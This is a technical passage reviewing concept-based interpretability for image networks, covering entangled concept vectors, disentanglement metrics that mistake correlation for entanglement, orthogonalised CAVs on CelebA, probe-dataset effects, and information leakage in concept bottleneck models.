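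The experiments covered 4,260 models and three sets of generated images. In one set, Träuble and colleagues correlated an object's size with the viewing angle and measured how hard it was to separate the two factors in the codes. This entanglement score was 0.08 without correlation and 0.38 at the strongest correlation, while the median for uncorrelated pairs of factors stayed at about 0.09. At the strongest correlation, one code typically captured size and angle changing together, and another captured departures from that pattern. These correspond to the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) that principal component analysis finds for age and eyeglasses. The effect was much smaller in the other two sets, where the scores rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

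One heavily entangled model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training images, and it placed them sensibly among its codes. This suggests that the entangled codes still contained the information about both factors and that only the axes were wrong, which a few labels might correct. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two entangled codes to the true size and angle. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. The linear correction failed in some cases where the correlation was spread over more than two codes or where a factor, such as colour, had no natural order.

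Träuble and colleagues got better results by training models on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without specifying which one. The pairs followed the correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed only a little within a pair. The models still often reached a perfect score on a standard measure of disentanglement, and plots showed that their codes lined up with size and angle. This agrees with the argument that one clean counterfactual pair reveals a concept's direction however strong the correlation is. It also suggests that the change in the concept can be small, as long as everything else stays the same.

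### Scores that mistake correlation for entanglement

Träuble and colleagues compared factors pair by pair because the usual measures, computed over all factors at once, did not reveal the problem. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found a more basic fault in the measures. They replaced trained networks with simple formulas that turned known factors into either a perfectly separated representation or a mixed one. They changed only the correlation between the factors, so any change in a score had to come from the measure.

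The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned variable with one factor and averages the correlations within the pairs. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on learning causal or independent factors and found that 25 relied on it. They proved that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation between two factors approaches 1. The readings of the two pattern CAVs for age and eyeglasses illustrate this. With the same vectors, the MCC is 0.78 on balanced photographs but 0.96 on photographs where age and eyeglasses have a correlation of 0.8.

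Other measures make the opposite mistake. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the variable most informative about a factor with the second most informative one, and a large gap is supposed to indicate clean separation. If age and eyeglasses are correlated, however, an exact eyeglasses variable is also informative about age, and MIG counts this as entanglement. Exact labels for the two would have a gap of 1 on balanced photographs, but only 0.47 on the correlated ones. In the experiments with at least five factors, the score of a perfectly separated representation fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

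DCI disentanglement, the measure on which Träuble's models did so well with pairs, has a related weakness. It is computed by training a predictor for each factor and checking whether each learned variable matters for only one factor. If one factor is an exact function of another, a flexible predictor can use the variable for either one, and the score of a perfect representation drops below 1. DCI also fell almost to zero for any substantial mixing, so it could not distinguish moderate entanglement from severe entanglement. These errors lower the score, so they cannot explain the perfect scores that Träuble and colleagues obtained.

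For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², the share of each factor's variance that a predictor can recover from all the learned variables together. R² hardly changes with the correlation, but it measures only whether a representation contains the factors, not whether it separates them. A linear mixture can score as high as a separated representation because the predictor can undo the mixing. For example, the pattern CAVs for age and eyeglasses get a perfect R², just like the clean vectors.

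With generated images, researchers can easily train on correlated images and compute the score on balanced ones, where both MCC and MIG distinguish clean vectors from mixed ones. For photographs of people, they need either enough examples of every combination of concepts or a measure that accounts for the correlation, such as the oracle impurity score, which subtracts how well the true labels predict each other.

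### From shapes to people

Failures on generated images are more informative than successes. If a method attributes a prediction to an irrelevant concept even when every label is exact, it is unlikely to do better on photographs with uncertain labels. But a method that can separate red from triangle may not be able to separate age from everything correlated with it, which is a harder problem.

The program can draw a red square as easily as a red triangle because its programmer defined colour and shape as separate settings, so there is a correct answer to what "red" contains. For age, somebody would first have to decide which features belong to the concept, and a program that draws faces with an age setting would only build in its programmer's decision. If the setting added only wrinkles, a vector that also encoded grey hair would count as entangled, but if it added both, the same vector would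 count as correct.

The correct answers in ToyBrains also depend on none of the concepts that shape the image causing another. If one did, as age causes grey hair, an auditor would have to choose either the total or the direct effect as the correct answer to compare with a method's score.

Generated images also contain only what the experimenter put there. In photographs, older people may differ from younger ones in posture, lighting or image quality, and these differences may be unlabelled. Träuble and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to high-resolution images and real tasks. They also note that the pairs of images that worked so well may be impossible to obtain for attributes such as sex and race, because nobody can change these in a person and then take a second photograph.

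## Concept vectors from labelled photographs

Researchers who use real photographs are limited to the combinations of features that occur, because they cannot draw the missing ones. Much of the research on separating concept vectors uses CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits from earlier examples. It contains 202,599 photographs, each labelled yes or no for 40 attributes, such as "bald", "smiling" and "wearing lipstick".

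### Attributes that occur together

Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated the correlations between these labels and found the strongest positive one, 0.80, between lipstick and heavy makeup. The label "male" has a correlation of −0.79 with lipstick and −0.67 with makeup. A clustering algorithm put most of the attributes into two large groups, one with makeup, smiling and "young", and the other with facial hair, signs of ageing, a heavier build, neckties and "male". Networks trained on the portraits learn these correlations. *Attention IoU* (2025) found that predictions for lipstick and "male" had an absolute correlation of 0.88, the highest for any attribute.

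Erogullari and colleagues trained two standard image networks to recognise blond hair in these portraits and then fitted a pattern CAV for each of the 40 attributes. The matrix of cosine similarities between the vectors had the same block structure as the matrix of correlations between the labels. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were very similar, while attributes that rarely occur together, such as moustaches and makeup, had vectors pointing in opposite directions.

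Two concept vectors can be much more similar than their labels. Park and He found a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.10 between neckties and different kinds of facial hair, but both occur almost only on men. Suppose half the portraits show men, a tenth of the men wear neckties and, independently, a tenth have moustaches, and no woman has either. The correlation between the two labels is then 0.05. But everyone with a necktie is a man, compared with 47% of people without one, so the pattern CAV for neckties includes 53% of the difference between women and men, as does the CAV for moustaches. If gender changes the activations three times as much as a necktie or a moustache does, and all three true directions are perpendicular, the two CAVs have a cosine of 0.74.

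### Making the vectors perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues separate the vectors after the network has been trained, without changing the network. Their method has five steps.

1. Fit a pattern CAV for every concept.
2. Calculate the cosine of every pair and arrange the results in a table. If all the vectors were perpendicular, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
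3. Add up the squared differences between the actual table and this ideal one. With the CAVs as the rows of a matrix C and the ideal table as I, the penalty is L_orth = ‖CCᵀ − I‖².
4. Adjust all the vectors together, in small steps, to reduce L_CAV + α L_orth, where L_CAV is the error of the ordinary pattern fit and α sets the weight of the penalty.
5. Keep checking how well each vector still recognises its concept, and stop if this gets too much worse.

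The check in the last step uses the AUROC, the share of random pairs of photographs, one with the concept and one without, that the vector ranks correctly. An analyst who cares most about certain pairs of concepts, such as necktie and moustache, can multiply their entries in the table of differences by a number β. The method then squares the entries, so a β of 100 makes each of these pairs count 10,000 times as much as any other.

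In both networks, 300 rounds of adjustment made the vectors completely or almost completely perpendicular. The same happened on a set of computer-generated birds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had a particular tail. In most runs, the average AUROC rose at first, then declined and settled at a slightly lower level. Erogullari and colleagues also tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, starting from random vectors. With α between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became perpendicular and the AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At larger values, the AUROC dropped sharply because the adjustment then did little to align the vectors with their concepts.

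The results behind the averages varied by concept. "Pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "black hair" hardly changed and "young" lost the most. CelebA has separate labels for grey hair, baldness, receding hairlines, double chins and bags under the eyes. A vector for "young" that is perpendicular to the vectors for all of these has to rely on the remaining signs of youth. The AUROC does not show whether the vector lost features that merely accompany youth or features that are part of looking young.

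To see how the vectors change a picture, Erogullari and colleagues used an image generator that turns a portrait into a list of numbers and back. Moving the numbers along the ordinary necktie vector added a necktie but also a moustache and eyeglasses, whereas moving them along the perpendicular one added the necktie with much less change to the rest. They show this for example portraits and did not count how often it worked. Rane and colleagues conclude from the ordinary vector's failure that the two concepts cannot be told apart from the representation alone, so any score computed for one concept at a time will credit both with what they share. The penalty is computed from all the concepts together, but it uses a rule about angles to divide what they share.

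### The timestamp and the box

In a second experiment, Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of the portraits with blond hair and on 0.5% of the others, so that a network could use the timestamp as a shortcut. They also put a white box on 50% of the portraits with a timestamp and on 10% of those without. They trained a network on these images, then tried to correct it with P-ClArC, a method that removes the part of the activations that lies along a CAV. They tested the network on clean portraits and on portraits that all had a timestamp.

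The uncorrected network did well on the clean portraits and poorly on those with timestamps. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector slightly improved accuracy on the timestamped portraits but significantly reduced it on the clean ones. With the perpendicular vector instead (α = 1, β = 100), the network did well on both.

Blond hair probably explains more of this damage than the box does. If a fifth of the portraits showed blond hair, 95% of those with a timestamp would show it, and 13% of those without. The ordinary timestamp vector would therefore include 82% of the effect of blond hair on the activations, but only 40% of the effect of the box. Removing this vector takes away much of what the network needs to recognise blond hair.

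A simpler way to keep blond hair out of the vector is to fit it only to blond portraits, with and without timestamps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking all the examples from one class for this reason. Erogullari and colleagues compared their method only with vectors fitted to both classes, so the experiment does not show whether their method beats fitting to one class. Fitting to one class would not keep the box out of the vector, though, because half of the blond portraits with a timestamp would still have a box.

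### Perpendicular vectors that still mix concepts

In the age-and-eyeglasses example, rotating the two pattern CAVs away from each other by equal angles recovered the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only because those directions were perpendicular.

Suppose instead that age moves the activations along (1, 0), eyeglasses move them along (0.6, 0.8), and the two labels are uncorrelated. The pattern CAVs then match these directions exactly and are 53 degrees apart. Making them perpendicular turns each one 18 degrees away from its true direction. The age vector becomes (0.95, −0.32), and a step along it removes a third of a unit of eyeglasses for every unit of age it adds.

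The AUROC would not reveal the mistake. If each activation has independent noise with a variance of 0.25, turning the age vector away from the true direction raises its AUROC from 0.97 to 0.99. This happens because the reading along (1, 0) is age plus 0.6 times eyeglasses, and the turned vector gives eyeglasses less weight. The best vector for reading age without eyeglasses is (1, −0.75), but the vector that changes age without changing eyeglasses is (1, 0). A single vector can do both only if the true directions of age and eyeglasses are perpendicular.

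Perpendicular vectors can also share a feature that has no label. In the necktie example, suppose that nobody has labelled gender and that an analyst makes the necktie and moustache vectors perpendicular by turning them equally. A step along the new necktie vector that adds one necktie also adds 30% of the difference between women and men and subtracts 40% of a moustache. An edited portrait might therefore have no moustache because the step subtracts the moustache that the added masculinity would bring. CelebA does have a gender label, which Erogullari and colleagues included, but the dataset has no labels for many other things, such as lighting or clothes other than hats and neckties.

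There is evidence that networks do not always keep concepts perpendicular. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that occur in passages of text. They could read each word's true direction from the network's weights. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", had overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network reconstruct one from the other. Such overlap was most common when the network had little room for the compressed lists or when training penalised large weights. Making these directions perpendicular would misdescribe the network. Because these were small networks trained on word lists, the result does not show how much concepts overlap in a network trained on faces.

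The angle between two directions is partly a matter of convention. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that it depends on how one measures lengths and angles in the activation space. For example, multiplying the second activation by 10 and dividing the weights that use it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes the angle between the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from 53 to 86 degrees.

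The argument for perpendicular directions is based on how models handle new combinations of concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, concept directions must be perpendicular for a model to recognise each concept regardless of the others. In the proof, changing a concept moves the activations exactly along the weights of that concept's classifier. The layer with directions 53 degrees apart lacks this property, since its age classifier has the weights (1, −0.75). The theorem describes properties the network itself must have, and adjusting the vectors afterwards does not change the network.

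In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) compared concept vectors computed from group means, which are the same as pattern CAVs, with vectors from a regression that estimates the effects of all the concepts together. They used photographs of objects and 256 concepts labelled by a language model that can process images. They fitted all the vectors to the output of small trainable layers added to a fixed network that matches images with captions. For this comparison, they trained the layers only for matching. The typical overlap between vectors was 0.171 with group means and 0.111 with the regression, where 0 means that all the vectors are perpendicular. Co-occurrence of the labelled concepts therefore explains only about a third of the overlap, and the rest must come from the representation itself or from unlabelled features.

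They then summed the readings of ten concepts present in a photograph and searched for that photograph among 278 images of unfamiliar kinds of object. If the vectors were cleanly separated, each additional concept should make the right image easier to find. They trained the added layers only to match images with captions for the first three rows of the table, and included a second training goal for the last two.

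| Vectors | Overlap | Right image in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Group means | 0.171 | 57% |
| Joint regression | 0.111 | 58% |
| Joint regression, then made exactly perpendicular | 0 | 66% |
| Joint regression, layers also trained to reduce overlap | 0.057 | 73% |
| Joint regression, layers also trained on the search task | 0.104 | 82% |

Making the vectors exactly perpendicular helped, and training the layers for either second goal helped more, but some overlap remained. Zhou and Gerych suggest that perpendicular vectors cannot fully cancel the overlap that remains in the activations. Training the layers changes the activations, but vectors fitted after those layers describe the new system, not the original network. The group means were best at recognising one concept at a time, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.87 for the version trained to reduce overlap. Zhou and Gerych expected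 this, because group means can use correlated concepts as clues. A fall in AUROC can therefore mean that a vector has become cleaner.

### Negative examples and probe datasets

The choice of photographs affects a vector before any correction. A pattern CAV is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, so changing the negatives changes the vector. The table shows this for the noise-free age-and-eyeglasses layer. The positive examples are always older people as they occur in the collection, 90% of them with glasses. The model's output depends only on eyeglasses.

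| Negative examples | Vector for age | Apparent effect of age on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people as they occur | (1, 0.8) | Raises it |
| Younger people without glasses | (1, 0.9) | Raises it |
| Younger people with glasses | (1, −0.1) | Lowers it |
| Younger people, 90% with glasses | (1, 0) | None |

All four sets consist entirely of younger people, so each seems a reasonable choice. Random photographs from the collection would give (1, 0.8) again. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues examined the worst case by deliberately altering a CAV to push the sensitivity scores of three image classes towards positive or negative values they chose. They calculated the change in activation space, so it is unclear whether a dishonest analyst could do the same by selecting real photographs.

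Collecting more negatives does not solve the problem. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that, as the number of random negatives N grows, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N and the vector converges to a limit. But that limit depends on the positive examples and on where the negatives come from. Positives are usually scarcer than negatives. Broden, a widely used probe dataset, has an average of about 50 images per concept.

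Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, on a network that classifies photographs by scene. For 32 concepts that occur in both datasets, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, although most vectors ranked the images in their own dataset well. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". They also tested a method that explains each class by a weighted list of concepts. For the hockey arena class, it listed grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, but playthings and roads with Pascal.

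Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets contain different mixtures of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in Pascal but 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Such a dataset could also repeat the correlations in the training data, so the resulting vectors may still encode more than the concept of interest. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, because many directions can separate the same two sets of images in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Comparing vectors fitted to two halves of the same dataset would show how much is due to chance.

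High accuracy on held-out photographs is weak evidence for the same reason. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers without any examples of the concept, and these were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. They also kept the object in each photograph but replaced the background with one from a random image. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary classifiers and from 80% to 54% for pattern CAVs, where guessing gives 50%. Vectors fitted to match the object's outline started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. Cutting and pasting also makes photographs look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop, but the smaller drop for the outline-based vectors suggests that backgrounds were the main reason.

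More training photographs improved the ordinary classifiers, but not the pattern CAVs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that averaging limits the influence of counterexamples. If 99 out of 100 horses stand in a pasture, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to include it. Outlines help with horses and cars, but age has no outline separate from the rest of the face.

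### What balanced samples cost

The remaining remedy is to choose photographs in which the correlated concept does not vary or is balanced. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 photographs from the age-and-eyeglasses collection, with 450 older people with glasses, 450 younger people without, and 50 people in each of the other two groups. Using only people without glasses leaves just 50 older people. Balancing all four groups by discarding photographs leaves 200, because each group can be no larger than the smallest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that such a small group may no longer be representative of the people it stands for.

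Weighting the photographs wastes less data than discarding some of them. If the analyst keeps all 1,000 but gives each group the same total weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 360 balanced photographs. Joint regression on both labels is equally precise here. With either method, most of the information about how age and eyeglasses differ comes from the 100 people who break the pattern.

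In CelebA, the size of these groups varies greatly between attributes. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) lists the share of women among the photographs with each attribute. The share is 21% for eyeglasses, which an analyst can easily balance by gender. It is 99% for lipstick, so finding 50 men would take about 5,000 photographs of people wearing lipstick. For moustaches the share rounds to zero, and weighting can't balance the groups if one is empty.

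Rare groups are also sensitive to labelling errors. If only 1% of the women wearing lipstick had the wrong gender label, those errors could account for everyone labelled as a man wearing lipstick. Park and He note that CelebA's documentation contains little information about who assigned the gender labels or how consistently. Before relying on such a group, an analyst would have to check its photographs one by one, which is feasible when there are only 50.

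## Models trained to predict through named concepts

An analyst who fits concept vectors has to take the network as it is, but the designer of a concept bottleneck model can shape the network during training by giving each concept its own output and labels. This doesn't guarantee cleaner concepts, because the labels only determine what each output must predict, and storing other information in the same output often improves the network's performance.

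### How a concept score comes to hold more than its concept

Most bottleneck models pass on each concept as a score between 0 and 1 rather than as a yes or no. Suppose a model has one named concept, age, and must predict whether a person wears glasses. As before, 90% of people fit the usual pattern (older with glasses or younger without). If the score only distinguished older from younger people, the prediction could be right at most 90% of the time. But the score can be 0.99 for older people with glasses, 0.9 for older people without, 0.1 for younger people with glasses and 0.01 for younger people without. Rounding these scores always gives the correct age group. If the second part of the model is flexible enough to treat the four values differently, its predictions about glasses are always right too.

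This raises the network's error on age only slightly. Training usually measures error by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a score moves away from the correct label. Compared with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 for everyone, the two extra values raise the average penalty for age by about 0.01, while the penalty for the answer falls from 0.33 to almost zero. In joint training, both parts of the model learn together to minimise a weighted sum of the two penalties. Hiding glasses in the age score would therefore reduce this sum even if the designer gave age 30 times as much weight as the answer.

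*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* demonstrates the effect in a small simulated task with two concepts. A jointly trained model that gave the concepts and the answer equal weight predicted the concepts about as accurately as a model that rounded its concept scores. But the jointly trained model's scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. When the weight on the concepts was only 0.01, these scores were distributed more like the answer than like the concept.

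Training the two parts separately removes this incentive. In sequential training, the first part learns the concepts, and the second part then learns from its scores. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels, so it cannot learn to exploit information hidden in the scores. Sequential training still uses soft scores, however, and these can carry extra information even though the first part was not rewarded for encoding it.

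*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) describes two 2021 papers that drew attention to the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues showed that the concept representations in jointly trained models contain information beyond the concepts themselves. They also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an output, and found that the learned concepts did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Mahinpei and colleagues extended the finding about extra information to all models with soft scores.

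Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to learn the concepts "4" and "5" using only images of those two handwritten digits. A classifier then used the two concept scores to sort the other eight digits into even and odd. When Marconato and colleagues repeated the experiment for their paper on GlanceNets, the classifier was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores presumably reflect how much a 3 or an 8 looks like a 4 or a 5. Marconato and colleagues argue that more labels for 4 and 5 would not help, because if the learned concepts are statistically related to the missing ones, a more faithful representation of the learned concepts also carries more information about the missing ones.

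### Correlated concepts in birds and traffic signs

A score can also represent the wrong concept. If two concepts each appear in half of the images and have a correlation of 0.89, they agree in 94.5% of images. A model that detects only the easier concept and reports it for both will be right about the harder one 94.5% of the time, in training and on any test set with the same correlation. On a test set where the two concepts are uncorrelated, it would be right about the harder one half the time.

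Heidemann and colleagues looked for such proxies in two real datasets. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and they used 112 of its labels, such as "yellow belly". The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. They defined 43 concepts for these signs, based on colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. Some concepts are nearly inseparable in these images. Birds with a blue forehead tend to have a blue crown, and the only octagonal sign is the stop sign.

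For each pair of concepts, they compared the model's accuracy on images that contained both or neither with its accuracy on images that contained only one, adjusting for unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. A model that recognises each concept by its own appearance should do about equally well on both groups. For the bird images, accuracy on images with only one concept fell as the correlation rose, and the gap between the two groups was widest for the most strongly correlated pairs. Of the 5,095 pairs they compared, 119 had a correlation above 0.6. The traffic signs showed a similar trend, but only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images for a comparison, so this evidence is weak.

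Editing individual images gave more direct evidence. After Heidemann and colleagues removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, the model still confidently reported the bill's colour, length and shape. It still made two of these three predictions after they removed the whole head. On traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 1 hardly changed the score for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both. The scores after removing the 2 varied widely among the five trained networks, so some may have relied on neither digit.

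They then rendered scenes containing two to four of six possible shapes, which let them control the correlation and test the models on scenes without it. In one experiment, they correlated a torus (a ring) with an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). Accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data, while accuracy for the torus did not drop. The drop did not show up on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlation as the training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43% of the time.

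A correlation between two concepts sometimes also lowered accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy fell to 45% for cubes and to 81% for cylinders, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that a network normally learns features that cubes and cylinders share, and that this one lacked them because it had not learned to recognize cubes. Training a separate network for each concept restored accuracy to 99% for cylinders but did not improve it for cubes.

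Giving more weight to images with only one of the two correlated shapes worked better. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy for the icosphere from 72% to 81%. Like balancing for concept vectors, this method needs some images that contain one concept without the other. Heidemann and colleagues tested it on only one correlated pair, whereas the bird dataset has many overlapping pairs.

### Keeping the extra information out

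The simplest way to stop a score from carrying extra information is to round it to yes or no before the second part of the model receives it. This doesn't remove proxies, because a score for "icosphere" that varies with the presence of the torus will still do so after rounding.

Marconato and colleagues designed GlanceNets to control what each variable represents. GlanceNets build on variational autoencoders and use labels to tie some of the latent variables to named factors. The other variables are used only for reconstruction, so the network can store information that no concept covers without passing it to the classifier. In tests on three datasets, with labels for 1% to 100% of the training images, GlanceNets aligned better with the factors than ordinary bottleneck models did in 13 of 15 comparisons.

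Better alignment did not prevent leakage. In the test with handwritten digits, the classifier sorted about 65% of the digits correctly using a GlanceNet without any further safeguard, compared with 64% using the ordinary model. In a second test, the models learned a shape's form, size and rotation while its position hardly varied. A question about position could later be answered with 90% accuracy from the ordinary model's scores and 99% from the GlanceNet's.

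The full GlanceNet therefore also rejects an image as unfamiliar if its variables lie too far from those of every training class or if its reconstruction is poor. The limits are set to accept about 95% of the training images. It rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits. When Marconato and colleagues replaced the answers for these with random guesses, overall accuracy fell to about 51%, which implies that accuracy on the accepted digits was still about 57%. Rejection mainly withholds leaky scores without removing the leaked information from them. It also offers no protection when the input is familiar, such as an older person with glasses.

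Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, address confounding between the concept labels and the images. For example, radiologists at a hospital with sharper x-ray machines may report more bone spurs, even though arthritis is equally severe at every hospital. A network trained on their labels may learn to recognise the machine. The method has two stages, based on instrumental-variable methods in statistics. The first predicts each concept from the task label, here arthritis severity, so the target for a knee becomes the average bone-spur label among knees with equally severe arthritis. The second trains the network to predict these averages from the images. Since the machine is unrelated to severity, the averages no longer depend on the machine.

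If the hospital with sharper machines also treated more severe cases, the averages would still include part of the hospital's effect. The first stage would change nothing in a dataset like the version of CUB that Koh and colleagues used, where all birds of a species already have the same concept labels. The method can also increase leakage. Whether a knee has a bone spur doesn't determine its exact grade of arthritis, but if the average bone-spur label is 0.3 for one grade and 0.6 for another, a score that matches these averages reveals the grade.

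Almudévar and colleagues propose a minimal concept bottleneck model that directly penalises extra information in its concept scores. Each score has a target that depends only on the concept's true label, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training penalises the score's squared distance from this target and adds random noise to the score. The penalty discourages small variations that could encode something else, and the noise makes them hard to read.

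To test the model, they left some features off the concept list and measured how much the scores revealed about those features beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives this as a share of the total uncertainty about the unlisted features, for an ordinary bottleneck model and for the strictest version of their model.

| Dataset | Unlisted information, ordinary | Unlisted information, strict | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strict |
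|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task is to name an object's shape, which the listed concepts do not determine. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage. Under the strict limit, accuracy fell to about that of models that pass on only rounded concepts. The ordinary model also retained features useless for the task, such as the viewing angle in Shapes3D (21%). Even the mildest version of the limit removed these completely.

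The limit was much less effective on real photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it removed almost nothing. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for highly varied images. Concept accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the ordinary model's on all three photographic datasets, so it could not be used to tell how much other information the scores contained.

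### What a low leakage score can miss

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured concept-task leakage in six bottleneck models on three image datasets. Models with rounded concepts had almost no leakage on any dataset, while models with soft scores consistently had more. The difference in accuracy was greatest on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts, such as parts of animals and vehicles, for 158 classes. There, the models with rounded concepts classified 9 to 10% of images correctly and those with soft scores 71 to 75%, although all of them predicted at least 98% of the concepts correctly. A predictor given the true concepts reached only about 12%, so about 60 percentage points of the soft-score models' accuracy must have come from something other than the named concepts.

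A score near zero doesn't show that a model recognises its concepts. Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of each concept's saliency map fell on the labelled part of the object. For the models with rounded concepts, the share was about 40% on birds, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part, a dataset with smaller parts. The figures depend on the method used to compute the maps, but all three methods tried gave low shares on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The benchmark also used synthetic birds in which one attribute replaced another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance.

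The measure examines one concept at a time, so it can also miss information about the answer that is spread across concepts. Suppose the last decimal of the age score is odd or even at random, and the last decimal of the beard score is odd or even to match it only if the person wears glasses. Neither decimal alone gives any information about glasses, but the two together show exactly who wears them. The measure can also return zero for a concept that the model predicts badly from something else, as with the age prediction made from blurred eyeglasses.

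One result in the benchmark looks like such a bypass. The minimal model of Almudévar and colleagues had the highest task accuracy on birds, 74%, but predicted only 72% of the concepts correctly, compared with 95 to 96% for the other models. It may have reached its answers without relying on the concepts as labelled, though Alshami and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Almudévar and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of about 96% for the same design on the same dataset, so the low score may instead come from differences in how the two groups trained the model or converted its scores into labels.

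### Correcting concepts by hand

In an ordinary soft model, users usually correct a concept by overwriting its score with a typical high or low value, such as the 95th or 5th percentile of the scores in the data. This erases any other information in the score. In the example with one named concept, an older person without glasses has an age score of 0.9. A user who confirms that the person is older would set the score to 0.99, and the model would then wrongly answer that the person wears glasses.

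Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues found this kind of harm in a controlled test in *Measuring What Matters* (2026). They generated images of fictional robots whose type depends on body features such as foot shape, and trained bottleneck models on five lists of concepts. The table shows the ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy before and after they replaced every uncertain concept value with the dataset's label. A standard network without concepts reached 88% accuracy.

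| Concept list | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by an image-and-text model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image-and-text model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

On the last three lists, giving the models correct concept values made them less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding left every yes-or-no answer the same, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had relied on the information that rounding removed. Anyone with a trained bottleneck model can run this check without concept labels.

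Results like these support the view that leakage destroys the meaning of a concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives the example of a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. Doctors assess the two separately, but correcting a leaky score for grade could also change the model's estimate of stage.

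Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends leakage where the concept list is incomplete, replies that the harm depends on how the designer trains the model. The main evidence is a bird identification test with only 22 named concepts. A model without leakage identified 48% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73%. Both predicted the concepts almost equally well. The leaky model was also trained to identify birds accurately when all its concepts had their true values. Corrections changed only the concept scores, and after several of them the leaky model was more accurate than the model without leakage was with all 22 concepts correct.

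Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used their concepts. Of the five units with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. When the leaky model was trained without the extra goal, it shared only 2.0 with the model without leakage. This is good evidence that the extra goal made the leaky model use the named concepts more like the model without leakage. But it doesn't show what the 500 other units contributed, and many small weights together can matter as much as a few large ones.

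The robot experiments also show that extra information is an unreliable substitute for a missing concept. The second list of concepts in the table covered only some types of feet, and 40% of the test robots had foot types that never appeared in training. With every concept corrected, the ordinary model was right about 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three other designs that pass on image information beyond the listed concepts. None did better than the standard network, even with perfect corrections. In one design, the internal representation contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a classifier trained on the familiar ones could not reliably use.

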